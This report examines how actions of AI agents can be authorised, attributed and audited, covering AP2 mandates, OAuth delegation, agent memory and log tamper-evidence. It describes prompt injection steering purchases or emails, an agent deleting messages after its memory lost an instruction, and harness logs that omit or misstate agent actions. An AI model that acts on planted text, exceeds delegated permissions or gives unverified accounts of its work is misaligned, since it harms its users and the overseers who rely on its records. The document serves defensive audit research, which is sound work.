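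Even the price limit can be ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its short example gives 100.50. A program that followed the definition would either reject this value or read it as about one dollar, though the writer presumably meant $100.50. This is a small error in a draft specification, but two companies that interpreted the limit differently could both produce valid signatures and disagree about what the user had allowed.

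Each merchant sees only its own order. If an open mandate allows either of two merchants, an attacker who has taken over the agent can sign an order with each, and both orders would pass the merchants' checks. The protocol forbids an agent to sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and suggests putting the signing key under the control of ordinary code that the model cannot override. The wallet, which sees both payments, may refuse the second, but the specification does not require this. If the user has allowed repeat purchases up to a total budget, someone also has to keep a running total, because the signed mandate does not change as the agent spends.

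Users may also change their minds after signing a mandate. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that an agent can produce a valid signature after the authority behind it has changed. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. An expiry time of an hour leaves little time for a change of mind, but an agent waiting for a price to fall might need a mandate that lasts for weeks. Blackburn and colleagues, who are describing their own company's product, propose checking the current authority just before payment and then issuing a single-use credential.

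### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

Prompt injection can lead to a purchase that passes every check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which planted text changed whether applications built on language models called outside services or disclosed data. AP2 allows for the risk that planted text could make the shopping agent choose a poor or malicious product, and relies on the user's limits to cap the loss. For example, a hidden instruction on a product page might steer the agent to the most expensive option the mandate allows. All the signatures would still be valid, and the mandates have no field to record which pages the agent read.

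The protocol provides evidence and leaves payment networks to decide who bears the loss. PayPal expects parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer to be accountable, not the agent. The protocol's documentation also lists the agent's developer among those who might be accountable. If an agent made a foolish purchase within its limits, the mandates would seem to support the merchant's case, because they show that the user approved the limits but not whether the agent chose well.

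Lumar (2026), a software company that tracks standards for agents, found early pilots but no verified production use by outside companies as of 28 July 2026. These records may therefore go untested in a real dispute for some time.

### OAuth grants and the AIMS draft

AP2's current scope excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another. Agents that do other kinds of work usually get their permissions through OAuth grants. A grant's access tokens usually expire quickly, but the authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A single broad approval may therefore cover months of activity, unlike the sneaker mandate, which covers one purchase within an hour.

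The IETF's draft on agent identity is known as AIMS, after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of how the draft came about, explains its central idea that an agent is a workload, meaning a running program that, like any other, needs an identifier and credentials. Kasselman and colleagues thought the industry already had suitable standards and lacked only a way of fitting them together, so they combine OAuth with an existing architecture for identifying workloads across several systems rather than propose a new protocol.

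AIMS is stricter than AP2 about consent given in the agent's own app, because it does not count a user's confirmation there as authorisation without a grant. AP2 lets the agent's provider collect consent in its own app and sign the mandate itself, as long as ordinary code runs the consent screen and the agent cannot use the signing key. These conditions give reasonable protection against a hijacked agent, but the AIMS rule protects better against a careless or dishonest provider, at least where someone other than the provider runs the authorisation server.

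### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes an agent's identity, from authorisation, which depends on what a person delegated and for which task. An agent whose identity is known may therefore still not be entitled to make a request. The difference matters most when several agents share a job.

Suppose Alvarez asks an agent for a client summary. The agent passes the work to a research agent, which asks a mail agent to send the result. If the first agent passes its own token along, the mail gateway records that agent but not the other two. If each agent signs in as itself, the gateway records the mail agent but not Alvarez. In both cases every call carries valid credentials, but nobody can trace the email back to the task that a person set, a problem called the attribution gap. A similar confusion arises when an agent works with an engineer's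 own permissions, because the log then shows the engineer's name.

OAuth has a partial remedy called token exchange. Each agent trades the token it received for a new one that names both the user and the agent now acting. The gateway could then record that the mail agent was acting for Alvarez, but the record still would not show whether Alvarez had asked for this email or for something else.

In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a fuller version called authenticated delegation. It adds credentials for agents to OAuth and to the sign-in standard built on it. A service that receives a request can then check which user delegated the work, to which agent and within what limits. This closes much of the gap if every agent in the chain passes on the evidence.

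Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, calls the weakening of this link across agents "attribution dilution". As a remedy, he proposes a trace tree, a branching record that links each step to the agent that delegated it. In the example, the email would sit below the research agent's request, which would sit below Alvarez's instruction. Besanson also limits an agent to the authority it shares with those who delegated the work, so a task does not gain permissions as it moves down the chain.

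For each tool call, Surapani and colleagues would record the ordered chain of people and agents behind it, the action, its target and arguments, the permission that covered it, the circumstances, and the source of the content that prompted it. They include the source because a tool's output can contain instructions. For example, an agent with permission to read an inbox and send email might send one because a message in the inbox contained a planted command. The chain of authority would look valid, and only the command's origin would reveal the problem.

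Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

### When an agent misremembers its permissions

A complete chain of authority is of limited use if an agent relies on a faulty memory of it. Agents that work for long periods condense their history into notes, which often include what the agents may and may not do. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, mention an email agent whose software condensed the conversation and lost the owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

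To study such failures, the researchers built a benchmark in which one model, the writer, turns an organisation's history into a memory. A second model, the executor, uses only that memory to decide how to respond to a request. A ledger that neither model sees determines whether each request was really authorised. The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on invented cases in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, none of which involved an attacker.

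In one case, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, and later narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record cannot grant permission, but the writer adds the record's wording to the memory. When a request for $6,000 of reception refreshments arrives, the executor places the order.

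Such errors were common when the writer updated structured records step by step without returning to the full history. Executors then carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests on average, compared with 0.8% when the writer saw the whole history at once. Once a false permission was in the memory, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers changed only the faulty memory, replacing it with a correct one, the executor carried out the unauthorised action in one of 390 trials, which is strong evidence that the memory caused these actions.

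The researchers then fed the agent's own log back into its memory for three rounds. After each request, they added a line stating what the executor had decided, and the writer updated the memory before the next request. A control started with the same memory and received the same number of updates, but with neutral content. The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, against 4 in the control. According to the models that the researchers used as judges, most of the failures arose when a writer treated a note as a grant of permission, although it recorded only that the agent had placed an order, declined a request or referred it to someone else.

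The rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points despite these invented permissions. The effect on legitimate work was larger. By the third round, the agents carried out authorised requests at a rate 14.3 points below the control. The loss was greatest in cybersecurity, where memories kept an average of 4.4 genuine permissions, against 5.8 in the control. There was no effect in finance. Cerruti and colleagues have not identified which log lines caused the genuine permissions to disappear, so the 171 false records alone do not explain the drop. The cases are synthetic and this test used a single run in each domain, so the exact figures may not carry over to real systems.

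The results complicate an audit because an agent whose stored permissions are wrong still follows them. An auditor who compared the agent's actions with those permissions would find that they agreed. To discover the error, the auditor would need the original grants and any later changes to them.

One defence was a filter that kept a permission only if everyone cited for it had the power to grant it. The filter cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates worked better, but used up to three times as much input to the memory writer.

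Another option is to store permissions where the agent cannot rewrite them. A merchant using AP2 checks the signed mandate, not the agent's memory. An agent that wrongly remembered a limit of $300 could attempt a $250 purchase, but the wallet would refuse to release the payment credential if the signed limit were below $250. Cerruti and colleagues did not test this kind of check, but their experiment with corrected memories suggests that it would prevent many of the errors.

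### Identities that stay hidden until a legal trace

Many schemes for accountable agents, including authenticated delegation, reveal who is behind an agent to at least some of the parties it deals with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides the owner from all businesses but lets a legal authority identify the owner later. Three of the four authors work for state bodies that take part in the system. The paper predates the public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 and reports no results from use.

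The system divides the information between two government agencies. A person first proves their identity, including through a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a data agency, a reference number for the person but not their name. The person then links each agent to this reference, and the centre issues the agent a credential stating that a verified person or organisation is responsible for it. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a new proof based on the credential, which the service keeps.

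If the agent later defrauds someone, the service's record identifies the agent. A legal authority can compel the centre to disclose that agent's reference number, and then the ministry to disclose the name linked to that number. Neither agency ever holds both records, and the victim cannot discover the owner without this process.

He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The division between the two agencies rests on law and organisation, not cryptography. Both belong to the same state, and no technical control would stop an improper request that reached both. Each agency can log its own disclosure, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace. The trace may also end with the wrong person, because someone could pay a stranger to register an agent and the system would correctly name the stranger as the registrant. If an agent creates sub-agents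 that share its key, the records cannot show which of them acted.

The guarantee covers only actions that leave one of these proofs or a signature. He and his colleagues concede that "off-protocol harms" can be linked to an agent "only through conventional evidence". Registration is voluntary, and services can accept calls without a proof. If Alvarez's agent had sent its email through a gateway that did not ask for one, the two agencies would have had nothing to trace, and an investigator would have had only the ordinary mail logs.

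## Testing one claim: "a person approves every external email"

The firm in Alvarez's case states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Nobody can check this claim as written, because the firm does not specify what counts as approval, which period the claim covers or which records would settle it. The firm could cite the click in the chat window to support the claim, a client could cite the missing grant to dispute it, and both readings would be fair.

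Zhao proposes fixing the claim's meaning before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise, a firm that had already seen the press email could decide that it had only ever meant a click by "approval". Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy, a scope, the records needed, who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict, and when the auditor can obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. The definition adapts a step from the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, under which a practitioner asks before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence will be obtainable.

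For the firm's statement, the four elements are as follows.

| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Scope | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
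| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorisation server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable |

P-7 is narrower than the original claim. The agent could paste a confidential summary into the body of an email, or send a link to the file, without breaching P-7. A person may also approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Zhao defends such batches, arguing that requiring approval for every action may encourage people to trust the machine and click. These choices are reasonable, but a firm could pass the audit and still advertise the broader claim. Zhao therefore advises operators to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim.

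The decision rule works like this:

- The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that no grant exists, the auditor also needs a grant log with no gaps for the period in question.
- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions conforms.
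- In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao wrote the records as a teaching example and did not run an agent. Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's configuration. It lists an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain, followed by an approval step. This shows that the agent could email anyone, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. But a configuration does not record emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the March claim is true.

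The auditor then obtains all three logs and turns to an email of 4 March, labelled tx-19. The agent's log entry contains a grant ID, g-5531. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that Alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed itself matches the other two. This email met P-7. The finding is strong because three separately written records agree, but it also depends on accurate clocks because approval and delivery were only four seconds apart. The claim about March as a whole remains undecided until the auditor matches every other delivery to a grant.

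The email to press@example.net, labelled tx-23, has a confirmation from the chat window but no grant. The gateway logged its delivery, and the hash matches the agent's entry. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none for this email. Tx-23 therefore contradicts the March claim. This verdict follows from P-7, which requires a grant, and does not show that Alvarez did not intend to send the email. If P-7 had accepted a click in the chat window, tx-23 would no longer contradict the claim, but it would not support it either, because only the agent's own software recorded the click.

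This verdict relies on a complete grant log, and a log can lose entries even if nobody tampers with it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and writes each decision to a hash chain. The service normally withholds its answer until the database has saved the record to disk. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no answer without a record. In a control, the database confirmed each entry slightly before saving it. Crashes then erased the records of seven decisions that the requesting software had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest ones.

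If the firm's authorisation server worked like Shaw's control, a crash could erase a grant that Alvarez had approved, and an auditor would then report a violation that never happened. Before contradicting the claim, the auditor should therefore ask how the firm knows that the grant log is complete, and should not accept an unbroken chain as sufficient evidence.

The verdict on email tx-31 is undecidable because the auditor knows that the log is incomplete. The agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

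That separate finding matters because without it, an operator who expects a bad verdict would benefit from losing the log. Zhao does not settle who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. A client could reasonably insist on a contract that treats a missing grant log as a breach in itself. The auditor could then give an honest verdict on the email without rewarding the operator for losing the log.

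The idea of treating missing evidence as a third possibility is older than AI agents. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) treated each fact in a log as true, false or unknown. Their program checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest for later checking. For tx-31, it would return only the question of whether a person approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment before the email went out. The researchers designed the method for US health-privacy rules, and estimated that it could fully automate the factual checks in 17 of the 84 clauses on disclosing patient information. Many of the other clauses depend on beliefs or purposes, which a person has to judge.

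In the last state, the agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software does not log, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same account, which would put it outside the claim's scope. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but this counts against the claim only if the agent sent it. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows where it came from.

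The press email alone contradicts the March claim. Each undecidable case still shows the firm something to fix. The agent should log a shared identifier with every email, the gateway should record which program sent each message, and someone outside the firm should hold a checkpoint of the agent's log. Zhao also suggests that the gateway check for a grant before delivery, which would have stopped the press email rather than just recording it.

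### The model and the same-records lemma

Some of these verdicts would be the same however skilled the auditor was. Zhao proves this in a simplified model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- Independent writers, here the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
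- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is one possible history of March, together with the records it left behind. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true, and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false. Consider two worlds that differ by one email, *c*, for which nobody issued a grant:

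| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Emails with valid grants | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Agent's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Gateway's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| The claim | True | False |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both worlds, so any rule must return the same verdict in both. Because "supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, a sound rule can return only "undecidable". This result, the same-records lemma, holds for any two worlds that leave the same records when the claim is true in only one of them. The gateway's log distinguishes these two worlds because it lists *c*.

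### Coverage, authorisation and integrity

One of the lemma's three corollaries is about coverage. If an auditor's independent records would look the same had the agent sent one more email in violation of the policy, no sound rule can return "supported". An auditor with only the agent's log is always in this position. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, one additional email that lacks a grant and is missing from the agent's log would make it false without changing the auditor's records, so the lemma applies.

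The corollary on authorisation concerns an auditor who can see every email but has no independent record of a person approving one of them. The click in the chat window is an example, because the agent's software could have logged it even if no person had approved the email. The auditor's records for the month would be identical in either case, so again no sound rule can return "supported". The argument also applies when the record of an approval lacks a detail the policy requires. If the grant log showed that Alvarez had approved an email to this recipient but did not identify the attachment, Alvarez might have approved a different file.

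The corollary on integrity extends the coverage result to cryptographically protected logs. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints cover only the entries in the log, so they verify in both worlds and cannot justify a verdict of "supported".

### Why refuting the claim is easier than supporting it

A single email can contradict the claim. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. Under the model's assumptions, the email was sent in every world that fits those records. No grant existed for it, because a complete log would contain one, so the claim is false in all of those worlds.

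Supporting the claim and contradicting it require different records to be complete. To contradict it, the auditor needs one email with no matching grant in a complete grant log, and gaps elsewhere in the delivery log do not matter. To support it, the auditor needs a complete list of the agent's emails and a matching grant for each, but the grant log can have gaps that do not affect those grants. Contradicting the claim is usually easier because one email is enough, but the lost hour behind tx-31 shows that this can fail too.

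Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, found a similar asymmetry in systems that gather reports from many machines. They assume that an attacker can block or delay reports but cannot forge them, so reports that arrive can prove a violation. A missing report may mean that nothing happened or that the attacker blocked it. They prove that a monitor with a deadline cannot always give a definite answer and always be right, so it must be able to answer "unknown". The violations they study are events, such as several machines together exceeding a limit. P-7 is harder to enforce because its violation is a missing grant, and an auditor can rely on an absence only if the log is complete.

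Kekatos and colleagues propose a remedy for incomplete evidence that would help the firm. Each machine numbers its events and periodically reports the highest number so far. A verifier who holds fewer events knows that some are missing, and a machine that sends no report by the deadline counts as unavailable. Each machine needs to send only one short message per period, however many events occur. In tests on a simulated fault campaign for a swarm of robots, this protocol never gave a false all-clear, whereas a simpler monitor gave three. If the firm's authorisation server sent the auditor a daily count of its grants, the auditor could detect that entries had been lost in a crash. The method assumes that each machine reports its count accurately, so Kekatos and colleagues require an independent witness for cases where a machine under-reports its activity.

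### Invented entries

The assumption that the agent never records an action it did not take can fail by accident. Software that records an action before taking it may crash in between. In Shaw's fault tests, the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the requesting software and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. An auditor could not assume that the corresponding actions had taken place. False entries can also be deliberate. The experiment on self-written logs that Zhao cites planted some, along with omissions.

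The three corollaries still hold if the agent's log can contain invented entries. More histories then fit any set of records, so a rule that must be sound in all of them has to be at least as strict as before. The auditor still needs independent evidence to support the claim.

The verdict on the press email is more vulnerable. The gateway's record proves that someone sent the email from the agent's account, but people may use that account too. Only the agent's own log entry ties tx-23 to the agent. If an employee sent the attachment from the shared account and then added an entry to the agent's log to shift the blame, the gateway's record, the hash and the missing grant would all be the same, but the email would be outside the scope of the claim because the agent did not send it. Without the assumption, tx-23 becomes undecidable for the same reason as the fourth email. A gateway that recorded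 the sending program could restore the verdict if the employee could not imitate that program.

Auditors can look for both kinds of error by comparing the logs in both directions. They can search the agent's log for each delivery the gateway recorded, which exposes omissions, and search the gateway's log for each email the agent recorded, which exposes invented entries. Accountants make the same distinction between completeness (every event was recorded) and occurrence (every recorded event took place).

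### Emails that avoid the gateway

The worksheet describes the gateway as one "that every external email must pass". If the agent can also reach an outside mail service directly, an unapproved email can leave the firm without changing any of the three logs. The coverage corollary then applies, and the auditor can no longer support the claim, even if every delivery at the gateway has a matching grant. The verdict on the press email does not change, because the gateway recorded that email.

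Zhao acknowledges that the corollaries give only necessary conditions for support, and offers a gateway that no action can bypass as an example of what else an audit needs. The firm would have to show that its network blocked every other route for outgoing mail throughout March. Network settings are direct evidence of which routes were open, although the agent's configuration could not show what it sent. The auditor would need a dated history of those network settings, since a snapshot taken in April might miss an earlier change.

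Products that check an agent's actions have the same limitation. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls before they run but does not protect against calls made outside the client it monitors. A complete record from such software covers only the calls that passed through it, and the agent may have made others.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Zhao's method extends *Auditable Agents*, the framework he published with Nian and other researchers in April 2026. That paper sets out what an auditor needs to judge a single action. It gives five conditions, called dimensions, and proposes two measures for each.

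| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows; amount of activity in the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
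| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started the task; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify the record |

Each dimension needs two measures because a record can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a log lists all eight actions the agent took for Alvarez but keeps only two of the four details needed to reconstruct each one. It covers 100% of the actions but only 50% of the details. Similarly, a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost one step or a thousand.

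A system counts as auditable if it meets thresholds on seven of the ten measures. Each deployment sets its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on how to choose them. A threshold of 95% for recorded actions might be adequate for finding common faults, but it would not support a claim about every email, since a single unrecorded action could make the claim false. Calculating the share of actions recorded also requires knowing how many actions there were, which an agent's log cannot show. Outside a controlled test, an auditor would need something like the gateway's log to get that number.

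### How one missing field can make a policy undecidable

The framework's main formal result concerns fields, such as a recipient or an approval time. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy requires, and *R* the set of fields that survive in at least one record relevant to the policy. The policy is decidable only if *F* ⊆ *R*. If even one required field is missing from all the relevant records, the policy is undecidable, however many events the system has logged.

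P-7, for example, requires a recipient and an attachment hash. If all the firm's logs kept only the fields on the IETF's minimum list, they would include neither, and an auditor could not decide whether any email met the policy, however many entries they read. But each field needs to appear in only one log. If the agent's log omits the hash but the gateway records it, the auditor can use the gateway's copy.

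Nian and colleagues call the result consequential but not deep, and the proof follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". The result is too strict if "required" means every field that the policy mentions. Suppose the only grant names the firm's lawyer, the email went to a newspaper, and no record of the attachment survives. The email violated P-7 whatever the attachment was, because the recipient was wrong. Garg and colleagues' logic would allow that conclusion, since a two-part requirement fails if either part is false. When a field is missing, an auditor can never confirm that an action complied but can sometimes still find a violation.

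The result also applies only to rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for prior approval. Whether the agent has broken a rule against revealing a client's identity depends on what the text means, and adding fields to the log may not answer that question.

### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues support the framework with three sets of measurements, covering checks before deployment, controls while an agent runs, and recovery afterwards. Each set uses a tool that members of the same research group built.

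For the checks before deployment, they cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, that produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), looks for risky patterns in program code and configuration files without running the agent. On the paper's own benchmark of 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms.

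The 617 findings are warnings about code, and the scan did not examine logs. Nian and colleagues plausibly argue that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a tool that accepts dangerous input can still log every call accurately. The number of real flaws may be well below 617. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of these reflected permissions that OpenClaw grants to its extensions by design. Nian and colleagues give no comparable breakdown for the six projects.

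Yuan and colleagues built software that checks each tool call before it runs. It extracts the text in the call, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The software blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers had selected. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of them database queries that resembled an attack.

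This delay is negligible beside the seconds a model often takes to respond. But the figure excludes the time a person takes to review a call, which the software limits to five minutes. Yuan and colleagues also do not list saving the record to disk among the steps they timed, and saving can be slow. In Shaw's system, which saves every record before answering, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision when demand was low. One customer's log could sustain a median of about 58 decisions per second on a single laptop. That is enough for an agent that sends a few emails, but it could slow a large group of agents that share one log.

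*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text when logs are missing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities with which it chooses words. The effect is too small to notice in any one sentence but detectable over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys scores successive stretches of the finished text against each key and looks for places where the best match changes. With four to six agents working together in several arrangements, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent.

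In a harder test, the researchers tried to identify which agent had caused a task to fail. After they removed the agents' names from the transcripts, three standard diagnostic methods found the right agent in at most 4% of cases. Adding the hidden signals raised this to between 21% and 24%, so an auditor who relied on them in place of names would still usually blame the wrong agent. Even with both the names and the signals present, the same methods succeeded in only 33% to 54% of cases, which means that part of the difficulty is in diagnosing the failure itself.

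The technique also requires that, before the dispute, every agent uses its key when it writes and someone keeps a register of the keys. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could remove or forge the signals. For tx-31, the technique might show which agent had written the email, but it could not recover the lost grant. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of recovery cannot check a policy or repair an altered record.

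The researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and Zhao has not tested the method for checking claims. Zhao proposes a trial that starts with complete records containing known violations. The researchers would delete fields, entries or the whole independent log, and re-sign a shortened version of the agent's log. They would then measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they reported a violation that had not occurred, and how long each check took.

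## The Hearsay experiment: can an agent's own record be checked?

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the trial Zhao proposes. They set AI agents to repair faulty software, altered some of the records that the agents' harnesses wrote, and measured whether people and other models could detect the changes. They then tested whether a log written outside the harness worked better. The study first appeared in September 2026, and the researchers extended it in November. Its title refers to the hearsay rule, under which someone cannot prove a claim in court just by showing that they made it earlier, outside court. An operator who defends an agent with the harness's own log is similarly using a system's earlier account of its actions to prove that the account is true.

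### What sixteen frameworks record

The researchers first audited the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, which supply the harness for an agent. Most, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are for writing software. A framework passed if it kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written, such as a second log or an outside checkpoint. None passed. Three kept a durable audit log, but an outsider would have to trust the harness that wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log. The same projects averaged 71% on nine other properties, such as automated tests and documented ways to extend the software, so poor engineering in general does not explain the result.

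Most of the frameworks fell well short of the standard. Fourteen kept no durable record of a session, or rewrote or deleted parts of the record in normal use. Only aider and DeepSeek's harness kept a session record that they added to but never rewrote. DeepSeek's harness also computed a checksum over its record, but a harness that falsifies an entry can compute a valid checksum for the falsified record.

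Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, scored each property three times and had to quote real lines of code as evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, repeated the audit and also found no framework that passed. Two people rechecked 33 of the scores and agreed with 26, but none of the 33 concerned tamper evidence, so the main finding depends on models' reading of code. That finding is still fairly convincing, because one working example would refute it and two more models looked for files that the audit might have missed.

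The audit covers only what developers publish, so it had to exclude products without public source code, such as Claude Code. Firms may also add other protections, as Alvarez's firm does with a mail gateway that keeps its own log. But a firm that installs one of the audited frameworks and adds no other protection will have only a record that its own software wrote and could have changed.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

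SWE-agent, one of the sixteen, is a harness for agents that fix bugs. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and SWE-agent left 37 of them out of the saved record. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs.

Most of the missing calls were requests that SWE-agent had rejected. In 21 cases, the model had requested several tools at once, which SWE-agent does not allow. Another 14 calls included a time limit setting, which SWE-agent does not accept. SWE-agent reported these rejections to the model and let it try again, but recorded neither the request nor the rejection. The researchers could not explain the other two missing calls.

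These refusals were harmless, but the gap is of the same kind as in Nian and colleagues' blocked-email example. SWE-agent also dropped calls when it ran with other models. Dai and colleagues examined 395 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 with misleading gaps or entries, 31 of them from SWE-agent. In one of those 31, SWE-agent had stored its own time-out message as if the model had written it.

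### How the experiment worked

The five harnesses were aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and the smaller, related mini-swe-agent. Each attempted fourteen tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changed data when it should only have shown what would change. The other six were real bugs from open-source Python projects.

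The 140 primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated them with DeepSeek V4 Pro and later with GPT-5.5. Throughout, the harnesses ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that separately recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed.

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the harness's records of the primary runs. Each model also received two files that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test from before the agent started, and a list of the final changes to the code. The model had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault, and say whether the agent had fixed it and whether anyone had altered the record. It had to support its answers with quotations, and a program looked up each one to find who had written the passage. Thirty-three people each did one part of this work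 without knowing the models' results.

### What readers learned from an unaltered record

Claude correctly named the fault in 91% of the primary runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. When the readers had only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%, so the record contained a lot of useful information. Claude did as well with the record alone as with the record and the two extra files.

These scores are probably somewhat high. Three model graders judged each answer, and it counted as right if two of them accepted it. The strictest grader accepted only 72% of Claude's answers, 59% of DeepSeek's and 49% of Gemini's. When three people graded a sample of 25 answers, they accepted 12, while the model graders had accepted 18. People who read the records themselves did about as well as the models being tested. Five people read one run of each task, and a majority named the fault in 11 of the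 14 tasks.

Readers had more trouble establishing what the agent had done along the way. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the sandbox's list of actions on the relevant files. Readers recovered between 33% and 40% of those actions in a typical run, and they rarely invented actions.

The quotations show why an outsider might not accept these accounts. On the nature of the fault, 49% to 70% of each model's quotations came from the two files that the harness had not written. On the steps the agent took, 2% to 9% did. This is partly due to the study's design, because the two files describe the beginning and end of a run and contain little about the middle. An investigator with only a harness log could likewise give a plausible account of the run but could not confirm most of it.

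### How readers overrated their evidence

An agent's statement that a test passed is weaker evidence than the test's output. The researchers therefore counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it accepts tool output that the harness itself recorded. They also asked the readers to label their own quotations.

| Reader | Quotations it considered corroborated | Quotations that were | Difference |
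|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 points |

In one record, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. A reader who quoted that sentence was quoting the agent's claim about the checks. People who classified a sample of 100 quotations agreed with the program on 82. In 10 of the other 18, they could not find the passage, so the program's labels seem reasonably reliable.

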